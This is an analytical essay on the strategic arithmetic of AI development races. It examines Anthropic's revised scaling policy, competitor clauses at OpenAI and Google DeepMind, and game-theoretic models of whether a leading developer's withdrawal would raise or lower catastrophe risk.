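The two promises to delay fit the arithmetic quite well, because a long lead leaves time before a replacement arrives, and replacement by careful rivals does little harm. But the promises don't cover the hardest case, in which rivals are close behind and Anthropic can't tell how careful they are. That seems to be roughly the situation in late 2026, so the promises may not require much now.

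If Anthropic thinks the industry's risk is high but goes ahead partly because others are dangerous too, it must publish a comparison with competitors and explain what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the decision. These requirements are a useful check on the replacement argument, although Anthropic still makes the comparison itself.

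### The defence and the charge

Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons for the change that had less to do with replacement. It had hoped that crossing a danger threshold would produce clear evidence to persuade others, but the thresholds proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but even a lengthy laboratory trial did not establish that the risk was high. Governments had also moved slowly, and some of the later safeguards looked impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cites the research organization RAND, which found that protecting models against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

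Williams and Freund, of the research organization GovAI, add that the old rules gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger enormous costs. They were unhappy with the new version at first, mainly because it dropped the commitment to pause. They came to think that dropping the promise openly was better than keeping it and later arguing that an exception applied. They still expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. They argue that if collective action is the real problem, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

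In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, argues that Anthropic broke a promise. He says people relied on the company's earlier commitments, and that abandoning them will make it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another. His best evidence is how Anthropic's staff used to describe the policy. When a critic complained that it did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and quoted the commitment to pause. Oliver Habryka, another critic, recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding, like being tied to a mast.

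Anthropic can answer that it had always reserved the right to revise the policy. Hubinger maintains that he was only explaining what the limits were, not promising that they would never change. This defence is fairly weak, because a company gains trust by repeatedly presenting a rule as binding. Even if it has the right to change the rule at any time, it is not entitled to keep that trust after doing so.

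Habryka, one of the critics, thinks the old rule was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people should hold the company accountable for having made it. Mowshowitz welcomes Anthropic's honesty in announcing the change before it had to break the rule, but he worries more that a company can use worse behaviour elsewhere as an excuse for almost any risk. His worry is partly justified. A developer can justify continuing on the grounds that others would take its place only if it really is safer than they are, and even then it can't justify taking more risk than it needs to stay in the race.

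### After version 3.0

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. In version 3.1, from April, it added that it might pause even in situations the appendix does not cover, and described this as mostly a clarification. In the July text, version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing" in such cases to make its models safer, but it remains free to decide not to.

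The six-week delay in November was at least consistent with that sentence. Anthropic moved the start of its next model's main training from November to January, and may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei also described earlier delays to commercial releases and to the use of a model inside the company. He said that no incident had prompted the new delay. So Anthropic still showed some unilateral caution after dropping the formal promise. But a six-week delay fits within a lead of a few months, and Johnson thinks Anthropic will not hold back alone while competitors pass it. The delay is therefore weak evidence of what the company would do if caution meant losing its position.

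### Competitor clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to remain more protective than the other developer. This exception is narrower than the one in the second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which could apply even if a competitor was only about to pass a threshold.

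The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* are closer to Anthropic's new approach. DeepMind argues that some safeguards benefit society much less unless every relevant developer adopts them. It recommends these safeguards to the industry and warns that its own adoption of the framework may depend on what others do.

OpenAI has since argued that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must ultimately set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Until governments do so, a single careless release could, under the conditional clauses, give several more careful developers grounds to lower their standards at the same time.

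## How rivals' safety effort changes when the leader withdraws

How careful a developer is may depend on whom it is racing, but the replacement arithmetic treats each developer's risk as fixed. Researchers study this dependence with race models, game-theoretic models in which competitors can sacrifice safety for speed. In the best-known model, a leader's exit reduces the danger if the new leader is far ahead of the next team, and increases it if the two are close.

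### The model

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine several teams competing to build the first "proper" AI. They do not call it general AI, but they assume it will be powerful enough to transform the world.

Each team starts with a fixed capability, c, and then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first, so more safety slows a team down.

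The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Only the winner's safety matters, since no other team builds an AI. A team receives 1 if it wins and its AI works, 1 − e if a rival wins and the rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. Armstrong and colleagues call e enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, at e = 0.5 a rival's success is half as bad as a disaster, and at e = 1 it is just as bad.

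The teams end up in a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. They might get there gradually, each cutting its precautions a little in response to cuts by the others.

### Why the leader watches the runner-up

Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing. If it chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. Overtaking is then worth almost s − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The second team will overtake if

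s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e

The leader can therefore raise its safety to Δ/e but no further. If its lead is at least as large as the enmity, it can be completely safe:

s = Δ/e if Δ < e, and s = 1 otherwise

Teams in third place or lower make no difference, because they would have to give up even more safety to win.

Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula with a brief explanation. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) later restate it in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, along with the average disaster risk that follows from it. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, build a two-state model in which luck also affects who wins, and recover the formula as the effect of luck shrinks to zero. They also find that the second team's safety is (1 − e)Δ/e. At that level, the second team's score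 equals the leader's, so the leader would lose if it became any safer.

### Taking the leader away

Armstrong and colleagues' formula can be applied to a leader that withdraws, although they do not consider that case. Suppose the leader's capability is 1.0, the second team's is 0.8 and enmity is 0.5. The leader is ahead by 0.2, so its safety is 0.4 and the risk of disaster is 0.6. The second team's safety is only 0.2, but that does not add to the risk while the team is behind.

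If the leader now restricts itself to specialized AI, the second team wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the third.

| Third team's capability | Second team's safety before | Second team's safety after | Disaster risk before | Disaster risk after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0 |

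When the third team's capability is 0.7, the second team is no more reckless after the leader withdraws than it was before. Risk rises from 0.6 to 0.8 only because the team that now wins is less careful than the leader was. When the third team's capability is 0.6, the second team doubles its safety, but this only matches the former leader's level, so risk stays at 0.6. A withdrawal can therefore make rivals more careful without reducing total risk. Risk falls only if the second team's lead over the third is larger than the leader's lead over the second was.

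In Artificial Analysis's late-2026 ranking, the best systems from OpenAI and Google tie just behind Anthropic's. If the scores measured capability as the model defines it, Anthropic's withdrawal would leave two teams exactly level, and neither would take any precautions. This isn't a literal forecast, because test scores are a crude stand-in for the ability to build general AI first, and the model leaves out other reasons companies have to be careful, such as lawsuits and their reputations. But the leader's nearest rivals do seem to be closer to each other than to the leader, which is when withdrawal does harm.

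How much harm the leader's withdrawal does also depends on enmity. If the two remaining teams distrust each other more than they distrusted the leader, they will be less careful than the table suggests. They could also try to reduce their enmity. Bova and colleagues study a windfall clause, under which developers promise to give away much of any enormous profit from AI. Losing then hurts less, because the winner keeps less. If both remaining teams pledged half of the prize to causes they valued as highly as their own profits, their effective enmity would fall from 0.5 to 0.25. In the case where the third team's capability is 0.7, that would bring the risk back down from 0.8 to 0.6. But the clause would take effect only once every competitor had signed, so the departing leader could not impose it.

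### The average over many races

A leader may not know how far apart its rivals are. Armstrong and colleagues deal with this by drawing each team's capability at random from a uniform distribution between 0 and μ, so that every value in the range is equally likely, and averaging the risk over all possible races. When μ is at least as large as e, the average for n teams is

1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ)

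This risk always increases with n, the number of teams, but that does not imply that every exit reduces it. Comparing three random teams with two is like removing a team at random, which may have a different effect from removing the leader.

With three or more teams, the average risk does not change when the leader leaves. This result is calculated from the paper's model and does not appear in the paper itself. If n + 1 points are placed at random on a circle of circumference μ, the n + 1 arcs between them all have the same distribution, by symmetry. Cutting the circle at one point and straightening it leaves the other n points at random on a line from 0 to μ, like the teams' capabilities. The arcs become the gaps between neighbours and at the two ends, so the gap behind the first team has the same distribution as the gap behind the second. Each exceeds a given size Δ with probability (1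 − Δ/μ)ⁿ. When the leader leaves, the second gap replaces the first, so the average risk stays the same.

The following averages are for three teams with μ = 1 and e = 0.5.

| Team that leaves | Average disaster risk afterwards |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.53 |
| Leader | 0.53 |
| Second team | 0.19 |
| Third team | 0.53 |
| One chosen at random | 0.42 |

Removing a random team helps only because that team might be the runner-up. If the runner-up exits, the leader's margin grows to include the gap between the runner-up and the third team, which gives the leader much more room to be careful. If there are only two teams, either one's exit leaves a single team with no reason to hurry, and the risk falls to zero.

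The average also doesn't account for the size of the leader's own lead, which the leader can usually see. When the lead is large, the other teams fall within a narrower range of capability and tend to be closer together. With three teams and μ = 1, a leader that is ahead by 0.4 should expect the next gap to be only about 0.2. At an enmity of 0.5, its withdrawal would raise the risk from 0.2 to an average of about 0.6. A large lead also gives the world more time before another team takes the leader's place, but the model doesn't count that time as a benefit.

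The result also depends on the assumption that capability is uniformly distributed. If exceptional capability is much rarer than ordinary capability, the gap between the first and second teams tends to be larger than the gap between the second and third. With an exponential distribution, for instance, the first gap is on average twice as large as the second, and the leader's exit raises the average risk. An exponential distribution seems at least as realistic as a uniform one, although rivals could keep the first gap small by copying the leader.

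### Hidden capabilities and luck

Armstrong and colleagues also consider the case in which teams do not know even their own capability. No team can then tell whether it is the leader, so any exit is random with respect to capability. Every team chooses a safety level of s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. With μ = 1 and e = 0.5, going from three teams to two reduces the risk from one third to zero.

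A more realistic possibility is that each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. A team with capability x then chooses

s = x/(e(n − 1) + 1)

again up to a maximum of 1. More capable teams are safer because they expect to win anyway. In the example with capabilities of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.7, the leader's safety is 0.5. When it leaves, the second team's safety is 0.8/1.5, or about 0.53. The risk therefore falls slightly, from 0.5 to 0.47, although the same withdrawal raised it from 0.6 to 0.8 when everybody could see everybody else. The second team does not know that a rival is close behind, so it does not panic.

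On average, however, the leader's exit raises the risk. In calculations from the model, averaged over all races with three teams, μ = 1 and e = 0.5, the risk rises from about 0.63 to 0.67 because the new winner is usually a good deal less capable than the old one. The average risk would stay the same only if enmity (e) were at its maximum of 1. Secrecy therefore seems to soften the effect of a close race without making the leader's exit safe.

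In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, two states race to build a dangerous military technology, such as a powerful AI system, and luck can let the worse performer win. The model's decisiveness parameter measures how reliably better performance leads to victory. When decisiveness is very low, cutting corners hardly improves a state's chances, so both states choose full safety. When it is high, a tiny advantage settles the race, and states that know they are closely matched abandon most of their precautions. Openness about capabilities can therefore make the race safer or more dangerous. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge of capabilities becomes more dangerous than private knowledge once decisiveness passes about 6.

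Their model has only two states, so the race ends if the leader withdraws. But it suggests that in a larger race, withdrawing and leaving two close rivals to compete would be most dangerous if the way to general AI is well understood and small leads matter. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one. Iteration describes the leading developers' current approach to general AI fairly well.

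Rivals can also misjudge capabilities that are hidden from them. In the late 1950s the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961, when it learned of the mistake, the United States had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. A developer's rivals could make a similar mistake after it withdrew. If they suspected that it was still secretly working on general AI, they would feel much the same pressure as before, and its exit would change their safety effort little.

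### States that can wait and learn

In Armstrong's model, each team chooses its safety level once. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can change their speed at any moment. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), states can postpone using a risky technology until they understand it better.

The model has three levels of knowledge. In each period, a state has some chance of moving up a level and must decide whether to use the technology now or wait. Using the most powerful version it can build gives a state the best chance of winning but also the greatest chance of a disaster that harms both sides. At the third level, a state has mastered the technology and can use it safely.

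Here a close race can be safer than an unequal one. A state that is level with its rival may use a weaker version of its technology that it understands well, while a state that is behind has to use everything it has to get the same performance. The laggard gambles on its inferior technology if it dreads losing and the technology has a decent chance of working. The leader may then act early as well, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. If enmity is only moderate, or the laggard has little hope of winning, the laggard waits, and the danger increases if it catches up.

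In a race between two states, the leader's exit solves the problem because the remaining state has nobody to beat and can wait until it reaches the third level. The benefit is greatest when the leader's presence was making a capable rival desperate. Armstrong's model has no such effect, because its laggards threaten to overtake the leader but never do.

With three states, the effect of a leader's withdrawal depends on which states remain. Stafford and colleagues find that their main results hold with more players, and that two leaders and one laggard can be the safest arrangement when enmity and the laggard's technology are at intermediate levels. If one of those leaders withdrew, the other would face the laggard alone. That would be relatively safe if the laggard had little hope of winning or little enmity, and dangerous if it was both hostile and capable. This is an inference, because Stafford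 and colleagues compare different positions in a race rather than the same race before and after an exit.

### Competitors that copy success

The teams in these models calculate their best choice, whereas competitors in Han, Pereira and colleagues' *To regulate or not* (2019) tend to copy whoever has done well. They race in pairs for "AI supremacy" in some domain, which could be specialized. Some always follow safety rules, some never do, and some start safely and then copy their opponent's last move. Ignoring the rules makes a competitor s times as fast (s is a speed here, not a safety level) but gives it a probability p of a setback.

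When supremacy is close and the final prize outweighs all income along the way, the outcome depends on p, the probability that cutting corners causes a disaster, and s, how many times faster cutting corners makes development. Everyone is better off if all teams play safely when p > 1 − 1/s, but safe behaviour spreads by imitation only when p > 1 − 1/(3s). If s is 1.5, these thresholds are about 0.33 and 0.78. Between them, competitors who imitate one another end up cutting corners, even though all of them would do better if everyone were careful. Having more teams in each race mainly shifts the upper threshold.

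No competitor in this model has a lasting lead, and one exit from a population of 100 would hardly matter. An exit could still have an effect by making the race longer. When supremacy is very far off, steady income matters more than the prize, and safe strategies take over at levels of risk where reckless ones win in shorter races. In one set of simulations, however, unsafe behaviour was usual in races of about 100 steps, and this shift appeared only beyond about 10,000 steps. A leader whose rivals are a few months behind could not plausibly lengthen the race that much by leaving.

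### Whether fewer firms means less danger

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) focuses on the number of competitors and the resources each one has. Firms in the model divide limited resources between speed, which improves their chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of doom but slows them down. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry shifts towards speed and the risk of doom rises.

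This is more favourable to withdrawal than Armstrong's model. When a firm exits, each remaining competitor should devote a larger share of its resources to safety. If the departing firm's chips and money go to the remaining firms, AGI always arrives sooner, but the effect on risk changes sign at a critical number of firms. According to a summary by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three economists work, extra resources may improve safety when there are few competitors, because firms then have enough for both speed and caution. In a crowded market, they would make safety worse.

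Above the critical number, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. As Dziuda explains, a catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win. One withdrawal might not bring the number of firms below that point. In the model, if a firm can convincingly commit to moving slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down too. A leader could make that commitment without giving up general AI.

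Polborn, one of the three, had earlier reached a nearly opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. In Polborn's (2025) model, the danger appears as soon as there are two competitors, and additional ones make everybody less reckless. The most reckless player alone determines how much risk-taking the race can sustain. If a careful leader left a three-player race, the most reckless player would still be in it, and the remaining two would probably take somewhat more risk. If the leader left a two-player race, the danger from competition would disappear.

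In all the models, if only two developers are racing, the exit of one removes the pressure on the other. The models give different results for larger fields, such as the one that includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues give the best case for leaving, but their main results do not depend on how close the remaining firms are to each other. In Armstrong's model, the effect of leaving depends almost entirely on that distance, which surely overstates its importance. A leader deciding whether to withdraw should probably treat a close race among its rivals as a serious warning, but not as proof that its exit would do harm.

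### Evidence from human players

No experiment with human players appears to have tested what happens when a leader withdraws. The closest is *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), which analysed the choices of 338 people recruited online and matched in pairs, each playing a company in a technology race.

In every round, both players chose safe or unsafe development. A player who chose safe development moved forward one step, while one who chose unsafe development moved 1.5 steps and earned more immediately. But unsafe choices increased the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback and lose all its earnings from the race. The maximum chance was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round, so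 the players didn't know when the prize would be awarded.

The predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance failed. People were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The clearest result from the analyses that the researchers chose afterwards is that people tended to act recklessly after their opponent did. Among players who were level and had just played safely, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent's last choice had been unsafe as if it had been safe.

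Players who were behind also seemed to tend to take more risks, but the evidence for this is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen safely, each step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. If the player's own last choice had been unsafe, the relationship disappeared or reversed. These comparisons also can't establish causation, because each choice depended on everything that had happened earlier in the race.

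If the pattern is real, a leader's exit could make the second team more careful, because it would now be ahead. But the third team would still be behind, and if it reacted by cutting back on safety, the new leader might well copy it. The experiment cannot show which effect would be stronger, because every race had exactly two players and neither could leave. Setbacks also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas in Armstrong's model a disaster ruins everyone. A direct test would need at least three players who share the damage from a disaster. Researchers would remove the leader from some races at random, vary the gap between the other two, and see whether the new leader was more careful when it had a larger lead.

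## When stopping alone is in an actor's own interest

A developer that stops alone still suffers if a rival causes a disaster. Stopping is therefore in its own interest only if it reduces the risk of disaster, or changes what its rivals do, enough to make up for the profit and power it gives up. Game theorists disagree about how often that happens. Some of their models predict a race however terrible the disaster would be, while in others a purely selfish developer slows down.

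### Two firms that can change speed

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) models two firms that each choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) at every moment. A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress, so racing for two periods adds two units. Safety, meaning alignment research and the preparedness of institutions, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1, which neither firm controls.

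There is no risk of disaster while the more capable firm is at or below the safe level of capability. Above that level, a disaster can happen at any time, and the risk per period stays the same or rises as the gap widens. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Pausing above the safe level doesn't remove the risk immediately, because existing systems remain risky until safety catches up.

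Before any disaster, a firm with capability A₁ whose rival has capability A₂ earns a profit per period of

exp(αA₁ − βA₂)

Each firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms' profits grow by α − β per unit of capability if they advance together. The firms discount future profits at rate r.

The risk may climb during a race, so Fudenberg and Koh condense it into one number, the effective hazard. This is the constant risk per period that would make racing from the safety line worth exactly as much as it is under the real, changing risk. If R is the value of racing forever, as a multiple of a firm's starting profit, then the effective hazard is

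h = 1/R − (r − α + β)

### When pacing beats racing

Suppose that g is 0.5, α is 0.3 and β is 0.2, so that net profit growth is 0.1. Two firms that start level on the safety line can pace together at speed 0.5. Their profits then grow by 0.05 per period without any risk. If they race, their profits grow by 0.1 per period, but they face the hazard h. Racing adds 0.05 to growth, so it is worth the danger only if h is below 0.05, or roughly a 5 percent chance of disaster per period. In general, joint pacing beats joint racing when

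h > (1 − g)(α − β)

Both firms may prefer pacing and still fail to achieve it. Fudenberg and Koh therefore look for equilibria that hold from any position the race might reach.

| Effective hazard | In the example | Which plans are equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.05 | Racing only |
| Between the two thresholds | 0.05 to 0.15 | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 0.15 | Pacing only |

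The upper threshold is the point at which slowing down is in the leader's interest even if its rival never slows down. The rival's progress reduces the leader's profit either way, so the leader weighs the hazard only against the growth it would give up by slowing down, which is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. Even then the benefit is temporary, because the rival controls the risk once it overtakes the leader.

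In the middle region, the leader's best choice depends on how the rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh give an example, with different parameters, of a leader on the safety line that is slightly ahead. Racing at once is worth 0.345 times the leader's current profit. Slowing down until the rival catches up is worth 0.340 if the rival then keeps racing, but by their formulas it is worth about 0.370 if the rival then paces too. The leader risks little by slowing down and could gain a fair amount, but it will still race if it is confident that the rival will.

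Faster progress in safety lowers both thresholds, to 0.02 and 0.06 at a safety speed of 0.8. But pacing also requires that safety not start too far behind. With a constant hazard of 0.10 above the line and a discount rate of 0.4, two level firms would pause only if safety could catch up within about 1.1 periods. If the wait were longer, they would race forever, because they would lose too much growth and face too much risk while they waited. The pacing equilibrium therefore offers little reassurance to people who think AI capabilities are already years ahead of safety.

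### What a firm can secure by pausing alone

Fudenberg and Koh also work out the lowest payoff a firm can expect in any equilibrium, including those in which firms reward or punish past behaviour. When a firm pauses briefly, its rival controls the risk. The rival would lose its own profits in a disaster, so it has a reason to let safety catch up, which also protects the paused firm and guarantees it a minimum payoff. Knowing this, either firm can count on a slightly higher minimum at an earlier stage, and repeating the argument raises the minimum towards a limit. The proof requires that safety moves at more than half the maximum speed, that the firms discount the future fairly heavily (r > α), and that they start level on the safety line.

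Wherever racing forever is an equilibrium, no guarantee can exceed what the firms get from it. Pausing alone can therefore guarantee a firm more than that only above the upper threshold, where the danger is high enough that racing forever is no longer an equilibrium. The firm must also be able to start again after its pause.

### Hidden models

Companies often have stronger AI systems in-house than the ones they sell. In a variant of the model, a firm's progress stays hidden and doesn't affect profits or risk until the firm deploys the system, after a fixed lag. A firm that has promised to pace can race in secret during the lag. By the time its rival notices and starts racing too, the firm that cheated has a lead it never has to give back.

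No firm paces when the hazard is below the lower threshold, and firms can sustain pacing at any disclosure lag when it is above the upper one. Between the thresholds, they can sustain pacing only if the lag is short enough. With the example's parameters and a discount rate of 0.4, the longest workable lag is about 0.3 periods at a constant hazard of 0.06, 1.9 periods at 0.10 and 6 periods at 0.14. If a period is a year, the firms would have to reveal their progress within about four months in the first case but could wait almost two years in the second. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from letting outside evaluators track their unreleased models, because earlier disclosure makes cheating less attractive.

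However, faster disclosure doesn't always help. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a companion paper from July, considers firms that cannot restart once they stop, and that suspect each other of being irrational and never stopping. Quick news makes it safer to stop first, since a rational rival will soon follow. But it also reduces the harm from waiting for the rival to stop first. In one example, each firm thinks there is only about an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational. The two might still stop together if news of a stop took more than about 2.3 periods to arrive. With somewhat faster news, each would wait for the other and neither would stop. Cooperation would return only once the average delay fell below about 0.6 periods.

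### Leaving for good

An actor that restricts itself to specialized AI goes further than pacing, because its speed in general AI is permanently zero. The outcome then depends on when the remaining firm would choose to slow down. The September paper does not discuss this case, but a result in its appendix about a single decision-maker applies. With its rival's capability frozen, the remaining firm's profits grow at the full rate α as it advances. Under a constant hazard, it paces only if the hazard is at least (1 − g)α, which is 0.15 in the example, whereas two active firms could have sustained pacing at a hazard of 0.05 or more.

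The threshold is higher because a firm that has left for good will hold back whatever its rival does, so it has nothing more to offer in return for the rival's restraint. When two firms pace together, each limits the harm its progress does to the other's profits, and each can threaten to start racing again.

The following values, as multiples of starting profit, come from the same example with a discount rate of 0.4.

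| Hazard | Both race | Both pace | One leaves: value to the leaver | What the remaining firm does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 3.03 | 2.86 | 1.59 | Races |
| 0.10 | 2.50 | 2.86 | 1.43 | Races |
| 0.25 | 1.82 | 2.86 | 2.00 | Paces |

At a hazard of 0.10, leaving is a mistake. The remaining firm races, the risk is the same as if both had raced, and the firm that left has lost more than 40% of what a joint race would have been worth to it. At a hazard of 0.25, leaving is better than a joint race, but the two firms could do better still by pacing together.

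A firm in this model never has a selfish reason to leave the race altogether, taking its rival's path as given. Only the leader creates risk, so a firm can stay behind the leader and earn more than it would by leaving, without adding to the danger. This depends heavily on the assumption that the second most capable system is harmless, which would be false if each general AI could cause its own catastrophe. The model also leaves out any income from specialized AI and counts a disaster only as lost profit. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that cared about harm to others would find pacing easier to sustain.

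Their July model is closer to permanent exit, since stopping there is irreversible. It also treats disaster as occurring at some unknown level of capability, so danger arises only while the frontier is moving. After one firm stops, the other continues until the hazard exceeds the proportional rise in profit from going further. With the profit function used above, the second firm's stopping point doesn't depend on where the first firm stopped, so an early exit doesn't change the final frontier.

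The result is different if the firms compete for shares of a market. A firm that is already far ahead has little more share to win, so it stops sooner. With one set of parameters from the July paper, two firms that both stay in the race stop together after about 3.5 periods, by which time the chance of disaster has reached 78 percent. If one leaves at the start, the other stops after about 1.9 periods, with a 44 percent chance of disaster, according to a calculation from the model. But leaving lowers the leaver's expected value from about 3.6 to 1.0, so a firm that cares only about profit would stay in the race, even though its exit would make everyone much safer.

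### Models that predict a race

Tan (2026) reaches a bleaker conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which first appeared in December 2025. The paper describes two states deciding whether to deploy AGI, which Tan defines as a system that performs all human cognitive tasks at superhuman speed and gives its first owner dominance in every domain.

The state that deploys first pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe and yields a value V, which the first state keeps almost entirely. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each state D. Suppose that the winner takes everything, π is 0.5, I is 10, D is 200 and V is 100. The expected payoffs are

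- going first: 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 200 − 10 = −60
- going second: −0.5 × 200 = −100

Both states expect to lose, but going first loses less. The expected cost of catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it cancels out. A state will therefore go first if V exceeds I/π, which is 20 here, although deployment is worthwhile in itself only if V exceeds 220. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". Doubling the cost of catastrophe raises the upper value to 420 but leaves the lower one at 20, so it widens the region without deterring either state. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, published a short version of the argument, which compares AGI to a product with a 50 percent chance of exploding. Nobody would build such a product for an ordinary market, but states might race to build it if they share the danger and only one of them benefits.

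The cancellation assumes that if a state waits, its rival will certainly deploy, and no more safely than before. Suppose instead that the rival deploys with probability q. In the example, the expected loss from waiting is then 100q, which is less than 60 whenever q is below 0.6. A state that could make its rival's deployment even moderately unlikely would have a selfish reason to wait, and the size of the catastrophe would again affect its decision.

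Tan adds that a state which believes itself safer than its rival has an extra reason to hurry. If its own system would be safe with probability 0.6 and its rival's with probability 0.5, going first reduces the expected loss from catastrophe by 20. That is more than the whole cost of deployment, so the state would deploy even an AGI worth nothing. This is an extreme form of the replacement argument, and by the same reasoning a state that knows it is more reckless than its rival has a reason to hold back.

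A RAND report leaves more room for cooperation. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, have two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. They define AGI as technology that can replace human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. The first country to build it receives A and the other receives B. If either has accelerated, both also pay a cost c. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a probability x of winning, which is less than one half. Accelerating is the better choice whatever the rival does if

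(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

With A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3, the left side is 16. If c is 10, both countries accelerate, although both would do better if neither did. If c is 30, mutual caution is stable, but so is mutual acceleration.

In a repeated version, the countries also earn returns from AI before AGI arrives. Caution is easier to sustain if it brings good returns in the meantime and AGI is probably far off. With the same numbers and c at 10, a country has to earn only about 0.7 more per round by staying cautious than by defecting if the chance of AGI in each round is 10 percent, but 6 more if the chance is 50 percent.

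Tan attributes the difference between the two models to timing, since Abraham and colleagues study countries that have yet to choose, while the states in Tan's model are already racing. That seems right, because the two models agree about a country whose rival has already accelerated. With c at 30, matching the rival is worth 30 and keeping to the baseline 14. Raising c lowers both figures equally, so matching the rival remains the better choice however bad the disaster. Even the RAND baseline is far from a specialized-only policy, since a country that keeps to it is still trying to build AGI.

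### A selfish case for a moratorium

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that self-interest can lead states to a moratorium on superintelligence, and sometimes lead one state to pause while its rival races. Aguirre, a co-author, is affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe.

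Each of two states chooses to race or to pause. A state that wins safely gets 1, and one that loses safely gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. In a catastrophe, both states lose C, which can be larger than the entire prize. The chance of catastrophe is 15 percent if the winner was racing and zero if it was pausing. Roussel and colleagues base the 15 percent loosely on surveys of researchers. A state that pauses is less likely to win but still can.

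How much it reduces that chance depends on σ, the uncertainty of the race. When σ is low, a small difference in speed nearly determines the outcome. The table, calculated from the formulas in the paper's appendix, gives the value of C above which pausing is in an actor's own interest even while the rival is racing.

| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | Rivals level | Leader, 0.2 ahead | Laggard, 0.2 behind |
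|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 8.9 | 1.4 | 16.4 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 3.6 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 5.9 | 0.6 | 11.2 |

A leader who is comfortably ahead will therefore pause alone with much less fear of catastrophe than a laggard would need. In the first row, if C is between 1.4 and about 3.6, the leader pauses and the laggard races. Pausing lowers the leader's chance of winning from 88 to 62 percent, but it also lowers the chance of catastrophe from 15 to about 6 percent, and the leader prefers that result.

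This is the clearest case in these models of one side stopping in its own interest, but it doesn't extend to a state that gives up general AI. The pause helps because the careful state may still win, which a state that has left for good cannot do. If the rival races regardless, leaving therefore prevents no catastrophe, and no value of C justifies it.

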